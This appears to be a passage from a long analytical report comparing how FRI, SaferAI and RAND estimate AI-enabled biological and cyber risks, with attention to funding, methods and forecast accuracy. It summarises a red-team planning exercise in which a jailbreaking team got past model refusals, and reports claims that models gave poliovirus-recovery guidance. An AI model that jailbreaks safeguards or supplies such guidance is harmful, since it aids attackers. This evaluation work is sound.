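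The largest pandemics matter even more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses a 0.002% annual risk of any given person dying in a genetically engineered pandemic, which is broadly consistent with superforecasters' estimates. Among eight billion people, that is 160,000 expected deaths a year. The paper also uses a 0.0002% annual risk of human extinction to represent superforecasters and 0.0228% to represent domain experts. Extinction alone would then account for 16,000 expected deaths a year using the superforecasters' figure and about 1.8 million using the experts'. These numbers come from different forecasts, and both may be wrong, but a disagreement over two hundredths of a percentage point can matter more than the whole gap between 300 and 1,500.

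The minimum also excludes attacks that kill fewer than 100,000 people, along with illness and economic damage. But some of the estimated risk may be unrelated to misuse. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a later FRI survey, Parry, Williams and colleagues counted both laboratory accidents and deliberate releases as "human-caused". If the 2025 panel understood the term the same way, its 0.3% estimate includes accidents as well as attacks.

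A median also doesn't show how much people disagree. In the later survey, the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. A few high answers can pull an average far above the median, so a planner who used the panel's average instead of the median would probably calculate many more expected deaths.

### SecureBio's part in the result

The VCT scenario attracted attention because a model had already met it. After seeing the panel's answers, Williams and colleagues gave the VCT to five teams of virologists to find out what score counts as human performance. OpenAI's o3 model matched the best team in April 2025. A TIME article republished by Wish Pittsburgh concluded that AI could now do what forecasters had said would make a pandemic five times as likely.

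SecureBio was involved in every step. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, it had developed the VCT with 57 virologists. Two of its staff, Seth Donoughe and Jon Sanders, are among the paper's thirteen authors. FRI and SecureBio then jointly showed that o3 had crossed the threshold. Coefficient Giving, which supports both organisations, probably paid for this comparison through its $37,000 grant to SecureBio.

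SecureBio benefits if people treat a high VCT score as a warning of an epidemic, because developers license the test and funders pay for more tests like it. Ideally, the organisation that makes a test would not also help write the scenario and judge whether a model has met it.

The arrangement still leaves less room for bias than it might seem to. The panel, not SecureBio, chose the 1.5%, and some scenarios other than the VCT produced similar increases. Anyone with the questions and access to o3 could check its score. The claim that a model matches "top" virologists is harder to check, because it depends on who joined the five teams, how long they had and how hard they tried.

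Readers who recognise the names in the author list will see the connection. The Forecasting Research Institute's post for general readers, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, says that FRI tested o3 "in collaboration with SecureBio". But neither the post nor the memo says that SecureBio made the test, who paid for the study, or what interests its authors have. Most people who quote the 1.5% will have got it from summaries like these, so a sentence of disclosure would do more good there than in the full paper.

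### An experiment to check the forecasters against

In August 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that studies what AI can do in biology, told FRI about a trial it was running. This was the experiment by Hong and colleagues in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without AI. The trial gave FRI a question about biological risk that would be answered within months, which is rare in this field.

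Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff told them what to achieve, such as keeping human cells alive through several rounds of growth, but they had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before an independent statistician divided them into groups. For the internet-only group, firewalls blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had submitted them.

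The core sequence consisted of three tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and the production of a harmless virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. AI seems to have helped most with cell culture, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was larger, 79.7% against 62.5%, and statistically significant. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. But between the second week and the eighth, the AI group lost some confidence in AI, while the internet-only group grew more confident that it would have helped them. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture than people who used them less.

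Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet-only group, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and simplified the cloning, so a novice working alone would face obstacles that their participants didn't.

The Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the study. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the ten-member advisory board, which commented on the design and authorised publication. The Forum, which frontier developers fund, therefore helped decide whether to publish a result that suited them. Staff at six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, helped with design and operations. The researchers declare no competing interests and write that funders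 had no authority over the study's design or conduct.

Their methods make it hard to see how a funder could have influenced the result. They registered the main outcome before the trial began, settled their analysis plan before learning who was in which group, and published their code. After the trial ended, they cut the yield required to pass the virus production task to a fifth of the original, because the amounts of material they had supplied made the first target unrealistic. They still didn't know who was in which group. A funder could more easily have influenced the design, through the choice of tasks and the eight-week limit. But the planners expected AI to double the success rate, so it's unlikely that anyone set out to design a trial that would find no effect.

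### What the forecasters expected

Before the results came in, Parry and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them.

| Median forecast of success on the three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Biosecurity experts | between 8% and 30% | between 16% and 40% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
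| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

All three groups overestimated how well the novices would do and how much AI would help them. The superforecasters came closest, and the virologists, who know the laboratory work best, did worst. Perhaps the virologists had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Hong and colleagues also cite research by Stefano DellaVigna and FRI director Eva Vivalt showing that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects that experiments will find.

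None of the differences between groups that FRI tested was statistically significant. When FRI redrew the sample many times by computer, superforecasters came out lowest and virologists highest in more than 75% of the draws, so chance could still explain the ranking.

How poorly the virologists did also depends on how one measures the error. Their medians imply that AI would raise novices' success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. AI made no clear difference, so the virologists were closer on relative uplift, even though they badly misjudged how many novices would succeed. A risk model that multiplies a base rate by an uplift factor needs good estimates of both, and no group in the survey estimated both well.

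Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and reconsidered the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and 9 raised it. The median estimate for all 65 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. For the 15 who had made the most accurate predictions about the trial, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

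These are small changes after a large surprise, though the trial's limits may have given the respondents good reason to move so little. A footnote in the post appears to put the original median of all 77 forecasters at 0.2%, while the main text puts it at 0.3%. If the footnote is right, losing twelve respondents changed the median as much as the trial did.

### Too slow on benchmarks, too high on novices

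FRI's panels have underestimated how fast AI would improve on biology tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners. Williams and colleagues' respondents expected AI to take until after 2030 to match a top team on the VCT, but o3 had done it by April 2025. Forecasters in the later survey expected AI to more than double novices' success in the laboratory, but it made no measurable difference.

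Relying on superforecasters doesn't solve this, although they did best on the trial. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, a partly machine-written reference page, reports on an earlier FRI tournament in which superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that later happened, while domain experts gave 24.6%. If those figures are right, the better group to ask depends on whether the question is about software or people.

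The two mistakes don't cancel out, because they affect different terms of the weighted average. The panel's timelines underestimated *p*, the chance that a model would reach the VCT threshold. The trial suggests that the panel also overestimated the risk if a model did reach it. Anyone who uses the fivefold increase and adds that AI has already passed the test corrects only the first error.

The trial bears directly on the 1.5% because participants could use models including o3, which had matched the virologists' best team. Even so, only about one in twenty of the novices with access to it finished the core tasks. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median risk reached 1.3% only when forecasters assumed that half of the participants would succeed. That is almost the same as the earlier panel's 1.25%, which assumed that half of non-experts could make influenza. The two panels seem to agree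 on how dangerous capable novices would be. The trial calls into question the assumption that a model with a high VCT score makes novices that capable.

The later survey also roughly tests whether experts would still give the 1.5% estimate once a model had met the condition. Its respondents first answered several months after o3's result. Their median estimate for 2028 was 0.3%, but it should have been near 1.5% if they had accepted the earlier panel's reasoning. However, they were a different group answering a slightly broader question, and they may have been counting on safeguards. FRI planned to ask the original experts the question again, which would be a fairer test.

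This evidence doesn't refute the 1.5% forecast. A model that can troubleshoot virology might help a trained biologist much more than an undergraduate, and the trial didn't include trained biologists. The forecast is also for 2028, and models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. But 1.5% is a poor estimate of the risk from a model that has merely passed the VCT. Policymakers who need a figure for mid-2025 models should start from the later survey's 0.2% to 0.3%.

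A second trial with newer models would show whether the panels have learned from their mistakes. The forecasters said that if a quarter of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, their median estimate of the risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. They don't expect that outcome. After seeing the first results, they predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. The middle half of their answers for 2026 ran only from 6% to 7.5%, which is remarkably confident given that the median forecaster had just been wrong by a factor of five on this question.

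## SaferAI: step-by-step models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specialises in managing risks from AI, asks about each step of an attack and calculates the total risk from the answers, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute asks its panels for the probability of a whole catastrophe. In December 2025, SaferAI published nine step-by-step models of cyber attacks. In seven of them, the AI systems of late 2025 raised the expected damage.

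People estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine models. For the other eight, SaferAI used estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. This let a small team produce estimates for all nine, but most of the figures depend on a product of one of the companies whose claims those figures could help check.

### People, money and ratings

Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, which started work in 2023. SCAI's *Siméon CAMPOS* (2025), a page on a Singapore government website, lists him as chief executive in April 2025. An undated profile on the OECD's AI website, *Siméon Campos*, calls him founder and board member. Henry Papadatos is the managing director, according to the OECD site's page *Henry Papadatos*. Eight SaferAI staff signed the report on the cyber models.

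The leaders know more about managing risk than about hacking. According to Manifund, a website for charitable grants, Malcolm Murray, the head of research, has over ten years' experience in risk management and was a managing vice president at Gartner, a business research company. Chloé Touzet, the head of policy, spent five years as a researcher at the OECD, and the head of standards was an aviation engineer. Adam Gleave, who funded SaferAI through Manifund, thought it had quickly become a reputable source on AI risk management. He also noted that many of the team were junior and the experienced members mostly came from neighbouring fields.

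Gleave gave SaferAI most of his remaining budget of about $125,000. Campos was drawing no salary at the time and lived on other grants, and SaferAI's leaders thought they could use more than €2 million. It is unclear who provides the rest of SaferAI's money. SaferAI said it had several institutional and private funders from the wider AI safety field but could not publish a detailed list, so developers may or may not be among them. By contrast, outsiders can trace Coefficient Giving's grants to SecureBio and the Forecasting Research Institute.

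This secrecy is awkward because SaferAI publishes ratings of how well frontier developers manage risk, a project that Papadatos led. The ratings make SaferAI less likely to go easy on developers to please them, but they also give it a public position to defend. It argues that developers measure what their models can do when they should be estimating harm, and a finding that AI adds a great deal to cyber crime would help that argument. SaferAI also contributed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for risk modeling, and works with the European Commission on risk modeling. If regulators required developers to quantify risk, demand for SaferAI's expertise would grow.

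None of this gives SaferAI a strong reason to prefer high figures, since a low estimate would equally show that such estimates are possible. SaferAI also published two results in which AI made attacks less damaging, which an organisation trying to alarm people could have left out.

### From a scenario to an annual loss

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method that borrows from nuclear power and financial services. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies that method to cyber attacks.

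SaferAI starts by choosing scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. It ranks attackers on a five-level scale from a RAND report, which runs from hobbyists to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It kept only scenarios that were realistic, historically common and different from one another, and in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. That last criterion makes it less surprising that AI raised the damage in seven of the nine scenarios.

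For each scenario, they calculate:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

To estimate an attack's probability of success, SaferAI splits it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under fourteen goals, such as getting into a network or moving between machines inside it. A goal counts as a step only if failing at it would make the whole attack fail. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step, assuming the attacker has completed the previous one, and the model multiplies these chances together.

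The team then fills in every quantity for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. In the scenario of ransomware against small companies, criminals steal and lock up a company's data and demand payment. Ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, and 6.4% of the attempts succeed. Each success causes about $0.8 million of damage, for a total of about $102 million a year.

Much of the evidence for such numbers comes from security companies, and it is poor. Their figures for the average ransom across companies of all sizes range from about $550,000 to $3.9 million. Murray and colleagues used $550,000. They took an average of $106,000 for companies of the right size, assumed it was a median, and scaled it up to estimate the mean. If it was already a mean, their ransom figure is about five times too high. Correcting it would reduce the total damage estimate by only about 16%, because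 most of the damage is the cost of recovery and only some victims pay the ransom.

They also checked whether the result was plausible. If everyone in the ransomware trade earned as much per person as these ten groups, ransoms would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted $813 million in 2024.

### From a benchmark score to a changed estimate

The team represents AI capability in the model with two benchmarks, which it chose from more than twenty. Cybench has 40 security puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. It had no reliable ranking by difficulty, so language models produced one and a security expert checked part of it.

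Each quantity in the model depends on one of the two benchmarks. Experts estimate how it would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve everything up to a given puzzle or flaw. Murray and colleagues report results for two levels of ability. The lower level represents the best systems of late 2025, which completed 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. The upper level represents a system that can do every task on both. AI has improved since then, so the lower level no longer describes the best systems.

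The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their answers in a workshop run by superforecasters and answered again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert and took eight weeks and about $10,000, so SaferAI used a language model for the rest.

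The experts found some of the questions hard. One gave a number three times lower than the baseline, apparently ignoring it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. That may be partly because probabilities can't go above 100%, while quantities like this have no upper limit.

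The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the result many times with randomly drawn inputs. Each time, the computer picks one expert, draws a value for each quantity from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. Together, these calculations give the average result and the range of uncertainty around it.

High guesses have a large effect on that average. For quantities without a natural ceiling, the team uses a distribution whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If someone thinks there are most likely ten groups of attackers, but their fitted range runs from 5 to 100, they contribute a mean of about 24.

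### How small changes multiply

In an invented example, an attack has five steps, and an attacker without AI has a 50% chance of completing each one. AI raises each chance to 60% and slightly increases every other factor.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per group per year | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |
| Chance of completing all five steps | 3.1% | 7.8% | 2.5 |
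| Damage per success | $1.0 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected annual damage | $31 million | $123 million | 3.9 |

The damage nearly quadruples even though no single estimate rises by more than a fifth, because the estimates are multiplied together. An expert who slightly overrated AI's help at every step would overstate the total several times over, even if each answer looked reasonable. Conversely, a few answers that slightly underrate AI's help can make AI appear to reduce risk.

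Murray and colleagues find out what drives an increase by comparing the logarithms of the multiples, which can be added together. In this example, the higher chance of success accounts for about two-thirds of the change.

### Results of the nine models

| Attacker | Attack | Expected damage with late-2025 AI |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to redirect a payment | Rises most |
| One to three criminals | Data theft and extortion | Rises |
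| One to three criminals | Theft and sale of login details | Rises |
| Group of about ten | Flooding a service with traffic | Rises |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against a small company | Rises |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware against a large company | Falls |
| Leading state-level organisation | Disruption of a smaller power utility | Rises |
| Leading state-level organisation | Disruption of a larger power utility | Rises |
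| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage against a weapons maker | Falls |

At the upper level of ability, the estimates were significantly higher again. AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. It affected different parts of the calculation in different scenarios, but the number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause of a change. The reasons Claude gave for this included attackers' limited infrastructure and the greater chance of getting caught.

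The team also looked for signs that AI would let criminals move on to larger targets, and found no clear ones for ransomware. More groups attacked small companies, but the number attacking large ones hardly changed. The results for power utilities were mixed. The number of attackers rose more for large utilities, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

The ranges behind these results are very wide. The table below shows Claude's figures for ransomware against small companies. Each cell gives the most likely value, followed by the range that contains 90% of the simulated results.

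| Quantity | Late-2025 AI | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Expected annual damage | $103 million ($9 million to $1.7 billion) | $196 million ($30 million to $2.9 billion) |

The top of the range for late-2025 AI is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely total, $103 million, isn't comparable with the $102 million that the team calculated for a world without AI, so their similarity doesn't show that AI makes no difference. The baseline is a simple product of best guesses, whereas $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution, which lies well below the average. Multiplying Claude's most likely values for each quantity, the same method used for the baseline, gives about $260 million,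 or two and a half times the baseline.

A reader could therefore use the same estimates to claim either that AI has no effect on this kind of crime or that it more than doubles the damage. Murray and colleagues compare averages, which is right for expected losses but makes the result depend heavily on the highest guesses. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

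### Claude in place of experts

SaferAI imitated a panel by having Claude answer as five invented cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. In each prompt, SaferAI gave Claude the baseline and asked it to work out what solving a given benchmark task would involve, then estimate how much a system that could solve it would help an attacker. One human expert then checked all the answers for implausible ones.

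Claude and the human panel both assessed the ransomware scenario, so their estimates can be compared to see how well Claude substitutes for human experts. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, and always within 15%. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times Claude's. Murray and colleagues conclude that their results from Claude may be systematically too low.

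That conclusion assumes the human panel is closer to the truth, which nobody has shown. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory, and cybersecurity experts could be making a similar mistake. Claude and the panel agreed on probabilities, but this isn't strong confirmation either, since both had seen the same baseline and may have stayed near it.

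Claude also made errors that don't depend on who is right. It sometimes predicted that a system able to solve a harder task would help less than one able to solve only an easier task, although its instructions said the more capable system could do both. In some scenarios, its ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. If the baseline allows for a few very large values and the estimate with AI leaves them out, the average falls even when the best guess stays the same.

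Murray and colleagues think this helped produce the two scenarios in which AI reduced the damage. Claude also argued in those scenarios that current tools would hinder or mislead the attackers. That is possible but unlikely to explain the whole fall, because a skilled state unit that found AI unhelpful could stop using it. The same habit may have hidden part of the increase in other scenarios, so the count of seven rises and two falls is weak evidence of where AI matters.

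There is also an independence problem unrelated to funding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied the estimates, and its Cybench score, taken from Anthropic's documentation, helped set the level of ability that the estimates are about. In effect, Claude was estimating how much it would help criminals. Nothing suggests that Anthropic influenced the results, but a developer's training could affect how cautiously a model talks about the dangers of AI, and outsiders can't inspect that training. Running the same prompts on several companies' models would be cheap and would show how much the choice of model affects the estimates.

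### The outside authors

Eleven of the report's twenty authors worked outside SaferAI, at RAND, Irregular, Cisco, Flare, Olabs, Harvard Kennedy School, the University of Edinburgh, the Alan Turing Institute, the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Another author had moved from SaferAI to Pour Demain.

These people bring the security knowledge that SaferAI's leaders mostly lack. Someone who deals with attacks for a living can tell whether a step in an attack is a real obstacle. This is hard to learn from public data because attackers don't publish their failed attempts and victims often hide breaches. The academics also have less commercial interest in the results.

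Irregular tests models for developers, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Cisco sells security products and could benefit if customers expected more attacks. These interests would favour different conclusions, and with so many employers involved, it's hard to see how any one of them could have steered the results. According to the report, the authors' views are not those of their organisations, so RAND's name on it does not mean that RAND endorses it.

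### Whether to ask experts directly

Some critics doubt that multiplying these estimates together works better than showing experts a new AI model and asking how much damage it will do. Experts could allow for more criminals taking up an attack as it becomes more profitable, and for companies spending more on defence as losses mount. SaferAI's risk models leave out both effects, because they treat the number of attacks and the damage per attack as independent and hold defences constant. Experts could also draw on everything known about the AI model, whereas SaferAI's method uses only two benchmark scores.

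SaferAI's researchers reply that people find narrow questions easier and are more likely to understand them the same way. Two experts who disagree about total damage may be imagining different attacks. The researchers also cite older research in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates, though they accept that combining the parts badly could cancel the gain. A company also couldn't use a single number for total damage to decide which step of an attack to defend against first.

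The critics are probably right about the total. Agreement on each step means little if experts would reject the way SaferAI combines the steps, and most of the uncertainty may lie in the formula itself. SaferAI has the better argument on finding weak points, because readers can see and change each assumption in its models. The two approaches could also check each other. SaferAI would like to ask experts about both the individual steps and the total, then use the direct answers about the total to correct its models, but it has so far lacked the time and money.

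The objection to the benchmarks is harder to answer. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests whether AI can deceive people, yet the largest increase in any of the nine models was for phishing, which relies on deception. Claude's stated reasons for that increase were personalised emails and research on victims. These reasons are sensible, but they hardly depend on the benchmark scores. The team also linked the size of ransom payments to Cybench, while admitting that the two are probably only weakly related.

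SaferAI accepts that relying on two benchmarks is probably the method's main limitation, and plans to add more realistic tests and records of real incidents. It argues that anyone can rerun benchmarks and that they allow estimates for systems that don't exist yet. An uplift trial can test only current systems, and nobody could run a realistic one on a state's top espionage unit.

SaferAI also assumes that every attacker has full use of the AI system, with no effective safeguards. A developer who says a product is safe usually means with its safeguards on, so SaferAI's figures can't directly contradict that claim. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying the result by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. They left out this step because attackers could still get around the protections of leading AI models.

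Models of cyber crime are easier to check than models of bioterrorism because cyber crime causes damage every year. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual losses hardly change, people can find the mistake. SaferAI had not yet compared its nine models with real incidents when it published them. The comparison would be difficult because defences improve and many victims never report an attack. But it could show whether Claude or the human panel was closer on ransomware, where their estimates of the increase can differ by more than a factor of ten.

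## RAND: a government research contractor with philanthropic AI money

RAND is a nonprofit based in Santa Monica, California, that has studied security and other policy questions for more than 75 years, mostly for the US government. AI misuse is one of its many subjects. For a single exercise on AI and biological attacks, RAND and a partner firm, Gryphon Scientific, had 45 researchers work for up to 80 hours each, while SaferAI had the resources for a human panel on only one of its nine cyber models. RAND has paid for its work on AI misuse partly with gifts.

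RAND has published two conclusions about AI and biological weapons that seem to contradict each other. In 2024 one team found that AI made no measurable difference to plans for an attack. In 2025 two other authors argued that existing models raise the risk. People can cite RAND in support of either position, so it matters how each study reached its answer.

### Who pays RAND

RAND's *Consolidated Financial Statements* report revenue of $555.7 million for the year to September 2025, about 76 times SecureBio's revenue for 2024. Contracts and grants brought in $426.2 million of this, and US federal agencies supplied 92% of the part that came from American sources.

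A RAND contract sets out the work, the timetable and the date of the final report. RAND writes that its topics and questions are "largely driven by client and grantmaker requests". It operates four federally funded research centres, which carry out studies for the US government and advise its leaders.

RAND lists the private sector among its sponsors, and *Services & Impact* mentions that RAND sometimes advises companies, which could include AI developers. But federal agencies supply so much of RAND's contract income that losing any one AI company as a client could not threaten its survival. SecureBio, which licenses its tests to developers, is more vulnerable to such a loss.

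The US government could do RAND far more damage. An administration that disliked a finding about AI could cut RAND's health or defence contracts, and colleagues whose jobs depended on those contracts might put pressure on the researchers. Nothing in the published biological studies suggests that this has happened, but the risk is a reason to ask who paid for a particular study, because a project funded by gifts is less exposed than one commissioned by a government agency.

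Gifts are also the part of RAND's income that is growing. Contributions rose from $32.7 million in the 2024 financial year to $96.7 million in 2025, or from about 6% of revenue to 17%, while income from contracts and grants hardly changed. These figures include pledges that donors have yet to pay, so a few large pledges could explain much of the jump. One donor, whom the accounts don't name, had promised roughly $35 million, about 68% of the gifts RAND was still waiting to receive.

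### Gifts at the president's discretion

Coefficient Giving recommended or made at least six gifts to RAND under its former name, Open Philanthropy, which still appears on the grant pages. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the largest of those for AI and other emerging technology, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* describes the latest. In each case, the money was for Jason Matheny, RAND's president and chief executive, to spend at his discretion.

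| Date | Amount | Uses that Matheny chose | Grant page |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Several programmes, including RAND's graduate school and a centre for China studies | Open Philanthropy |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
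| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | Several programmes, including a research fund and a centre for China studies | Good Ventures |
| Before November 2025 | $14 million | Biosecurity research and training | Open Philanthropy |

These gifts total $41 million, more than twice what the same funder gave the Forecasting Research Institute, but RAND depends on that funder far less than the institute does. Grantable's *The Rand Corporation* lists $39.3 million from Good Ventures in 2023 and 2024, probably including many of the same gifts as the table. Averaged over the two years, that is about 4% of RAND's annual revenue, so RAND could continue operating without this funder.

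RAND's AI and biosecurity researchers might not be so secure. The accounts cover RAND as a whole, so they don't show how much of these researchers' budget comes from gifts. Other donors with an interest in AI risk have also contributed. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records $1 million in 2025 from Jaan Tallinn, who has given to the Frontier Model Forum's safety fund as well.

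A discretionary gift lets Matheny start work that no client has asked for and move money when a question proves more or less important than expected. This is useful for AI risk, where a government agency may not commission a study until the danger is obvious. A gift also gives the donor less influence over any one report than a contract would, because Matheny and the donor don't agree in advance on a question, a method or a delivery date.

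The donor's influence comes earlier, when it decides whom to trust. Open Philanthropy explained the $5.5 million gift by saying it had been impressed by Matheny's past work, including at the White House and at IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. A donor who gives on that basis can expect him to spend the money on problems they both consider important. The uses Matheny chose all fell within Open Philanthropy's own programmes on biosecurity or advanced AI, and he had a reason to keep choosing such uses if he wanted another gift.

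Those programme labels are imprecise, though. The funder filed the $10.5 million gift under potential risks from advanced AI, but part of it went to a graduate school and a centre for China studies. Adding up the gifts therefore overstates what RAND has spent on AI misuse, possibly by a lot.

### An exercise in planning an attack

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether AI helped people plan a biological attack. They used a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of attackers. The exercise measured uplift only at the planning stage and involved no laboratory work.

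The main experiment had twelve teams of three. The suggested makeup of each team was a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone who knew language models. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios, each with a different kind of attacker, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, another had the internet and a language model called "LLM A", and the third had the internet and "LLM B". The researchers assigned these tools at random, and the teams had seven weeks to write a plan.

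Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They gave initial scores separately, met for two days to argue about their differences, and scored again. A plan's overall "viability" was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

This formula penalizes a plan that is strong in one respect but very weak in the other. One team scored 4.50 for operations but 1.25 for biology, which gave it a viability score of 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88.

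| Teams | Average viability |
|---|---|
| Internet only (4 teams) | 3.52 |
| Internet and LLM A (4 teams) | 3.64 |
| Internet and LLM B (4 teams) | 2.96 |
| All teams with AI (8 teams) | 3.30 |

Teams with AI did slightly worse, by 0.22 points, but chance could easily produce a difference of that size (*p* = 0.64). Every plan had serious problems. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully help plan a biological attack.

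### What twelve plans can show

With so few teams, the result is less precise than that conclusion suggests. The published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with AI to about 0.8 points better. A gain of 0.8 would have raised the average plan's score from 3.5 to 4.3, which would still have been a bad plan. The exercise therefore makes a dramatic effect unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. Mouton and colleagues thought that differences between teams mattered more than access to AI, and they wanted more teams in future work.

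They also offered three explanations for finding no difference. The researchers may have been poor stand-ins for real attackers, the experiment's design may have made it hard to produce a good plan, or biological attacks may simply be very difficult. Only the last explanation is reassuring, and the results are consistent with all three.

The models' refusals also make the result harder to interpret. LLM A declined many detailed questions, and its users went back to search engines. LLM B answered more readily, but some of its users felt they had to check its responses. The exercise tested products with their safeguards on, so the null result may partly reflect refusals rather than gaps in the models' knowledge. Hong and colleagues later avoided this ambiguity in their laboratory trial by running the models without safety classifiers.

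Mouton and colleagues added a team skilled at jailbreaking to test how much the safeguards mattered. Its plan scored 5.24, the highest of any team. But the team started late, and only four experts scored its plan, without the joint discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Half a point less would put it below the best ordinary team, which scored 5.11. After reading the chat logs and talking to the team, Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score to careful reading of published research, with little help from the model.

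Two further teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or AI. Despite having a language model, they came last and third from last out of fifteen. AI might make the most difference for people like these. Their low scores show that the 2023 models didn't turn them into competent planners, but no comparable team worked without a model, so it's unclear whether the models helped.

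Mouton and colleagues counted AI as an advantage only if it gave an attacker useful information that was not otherwise readily accessible. Both models produced disturbing text ("unfortunate outputs" in the report), but most of it matched what was already online. The standard is sensible for information but too strict if the main benefit of AI is speed, or an explanation pitched at the user's level. One team said that LLM A only saved time. Since every team had the same seven weeks, saved time would affect a team's score only if the team used it to improve its plan.

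The report is also hard to use as a check on any developer because it doesn't name the two models. It thanks AI laboratories and industry partners for access to them. Readers can learn that one company's model refused more than another's, but not which company should improve its safeguards.

### The paper that came to the opposite conclusion

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that tacit knowledge is a lower barrier to attackers than safety assessments have assumed, and that relying on it gives people false comfort. The barrier matters because a chatbot that can only supply words isn't much help if making a pathogen depends on unwritten skill.

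One of their main examples, from outside biology, is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. They also look at past efforts to write down the steps for producing viruses. From these cases they list what a person needs to succeed at a technical project, and they argue that language models can put these requirements into words.

Then they questioned three models from 2024: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They report that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA, a task they consider representative of making other viruses. They conclude that models can already guide a motivated person towards a biological weapon. They recommend better benchmarks, based on their list, but say that even these may not be enough.

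The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes do difficult chemistry. It is weak evidence of how often such people succeed, because those who try and give up are much less likely to become case studies. Mouton and colleagues cite a contrasting case, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which they say failed with biological weapons because it didn't understand the bacterium it was working with. Growing organisms may also demand more hands-on skill than mixing chemicals.

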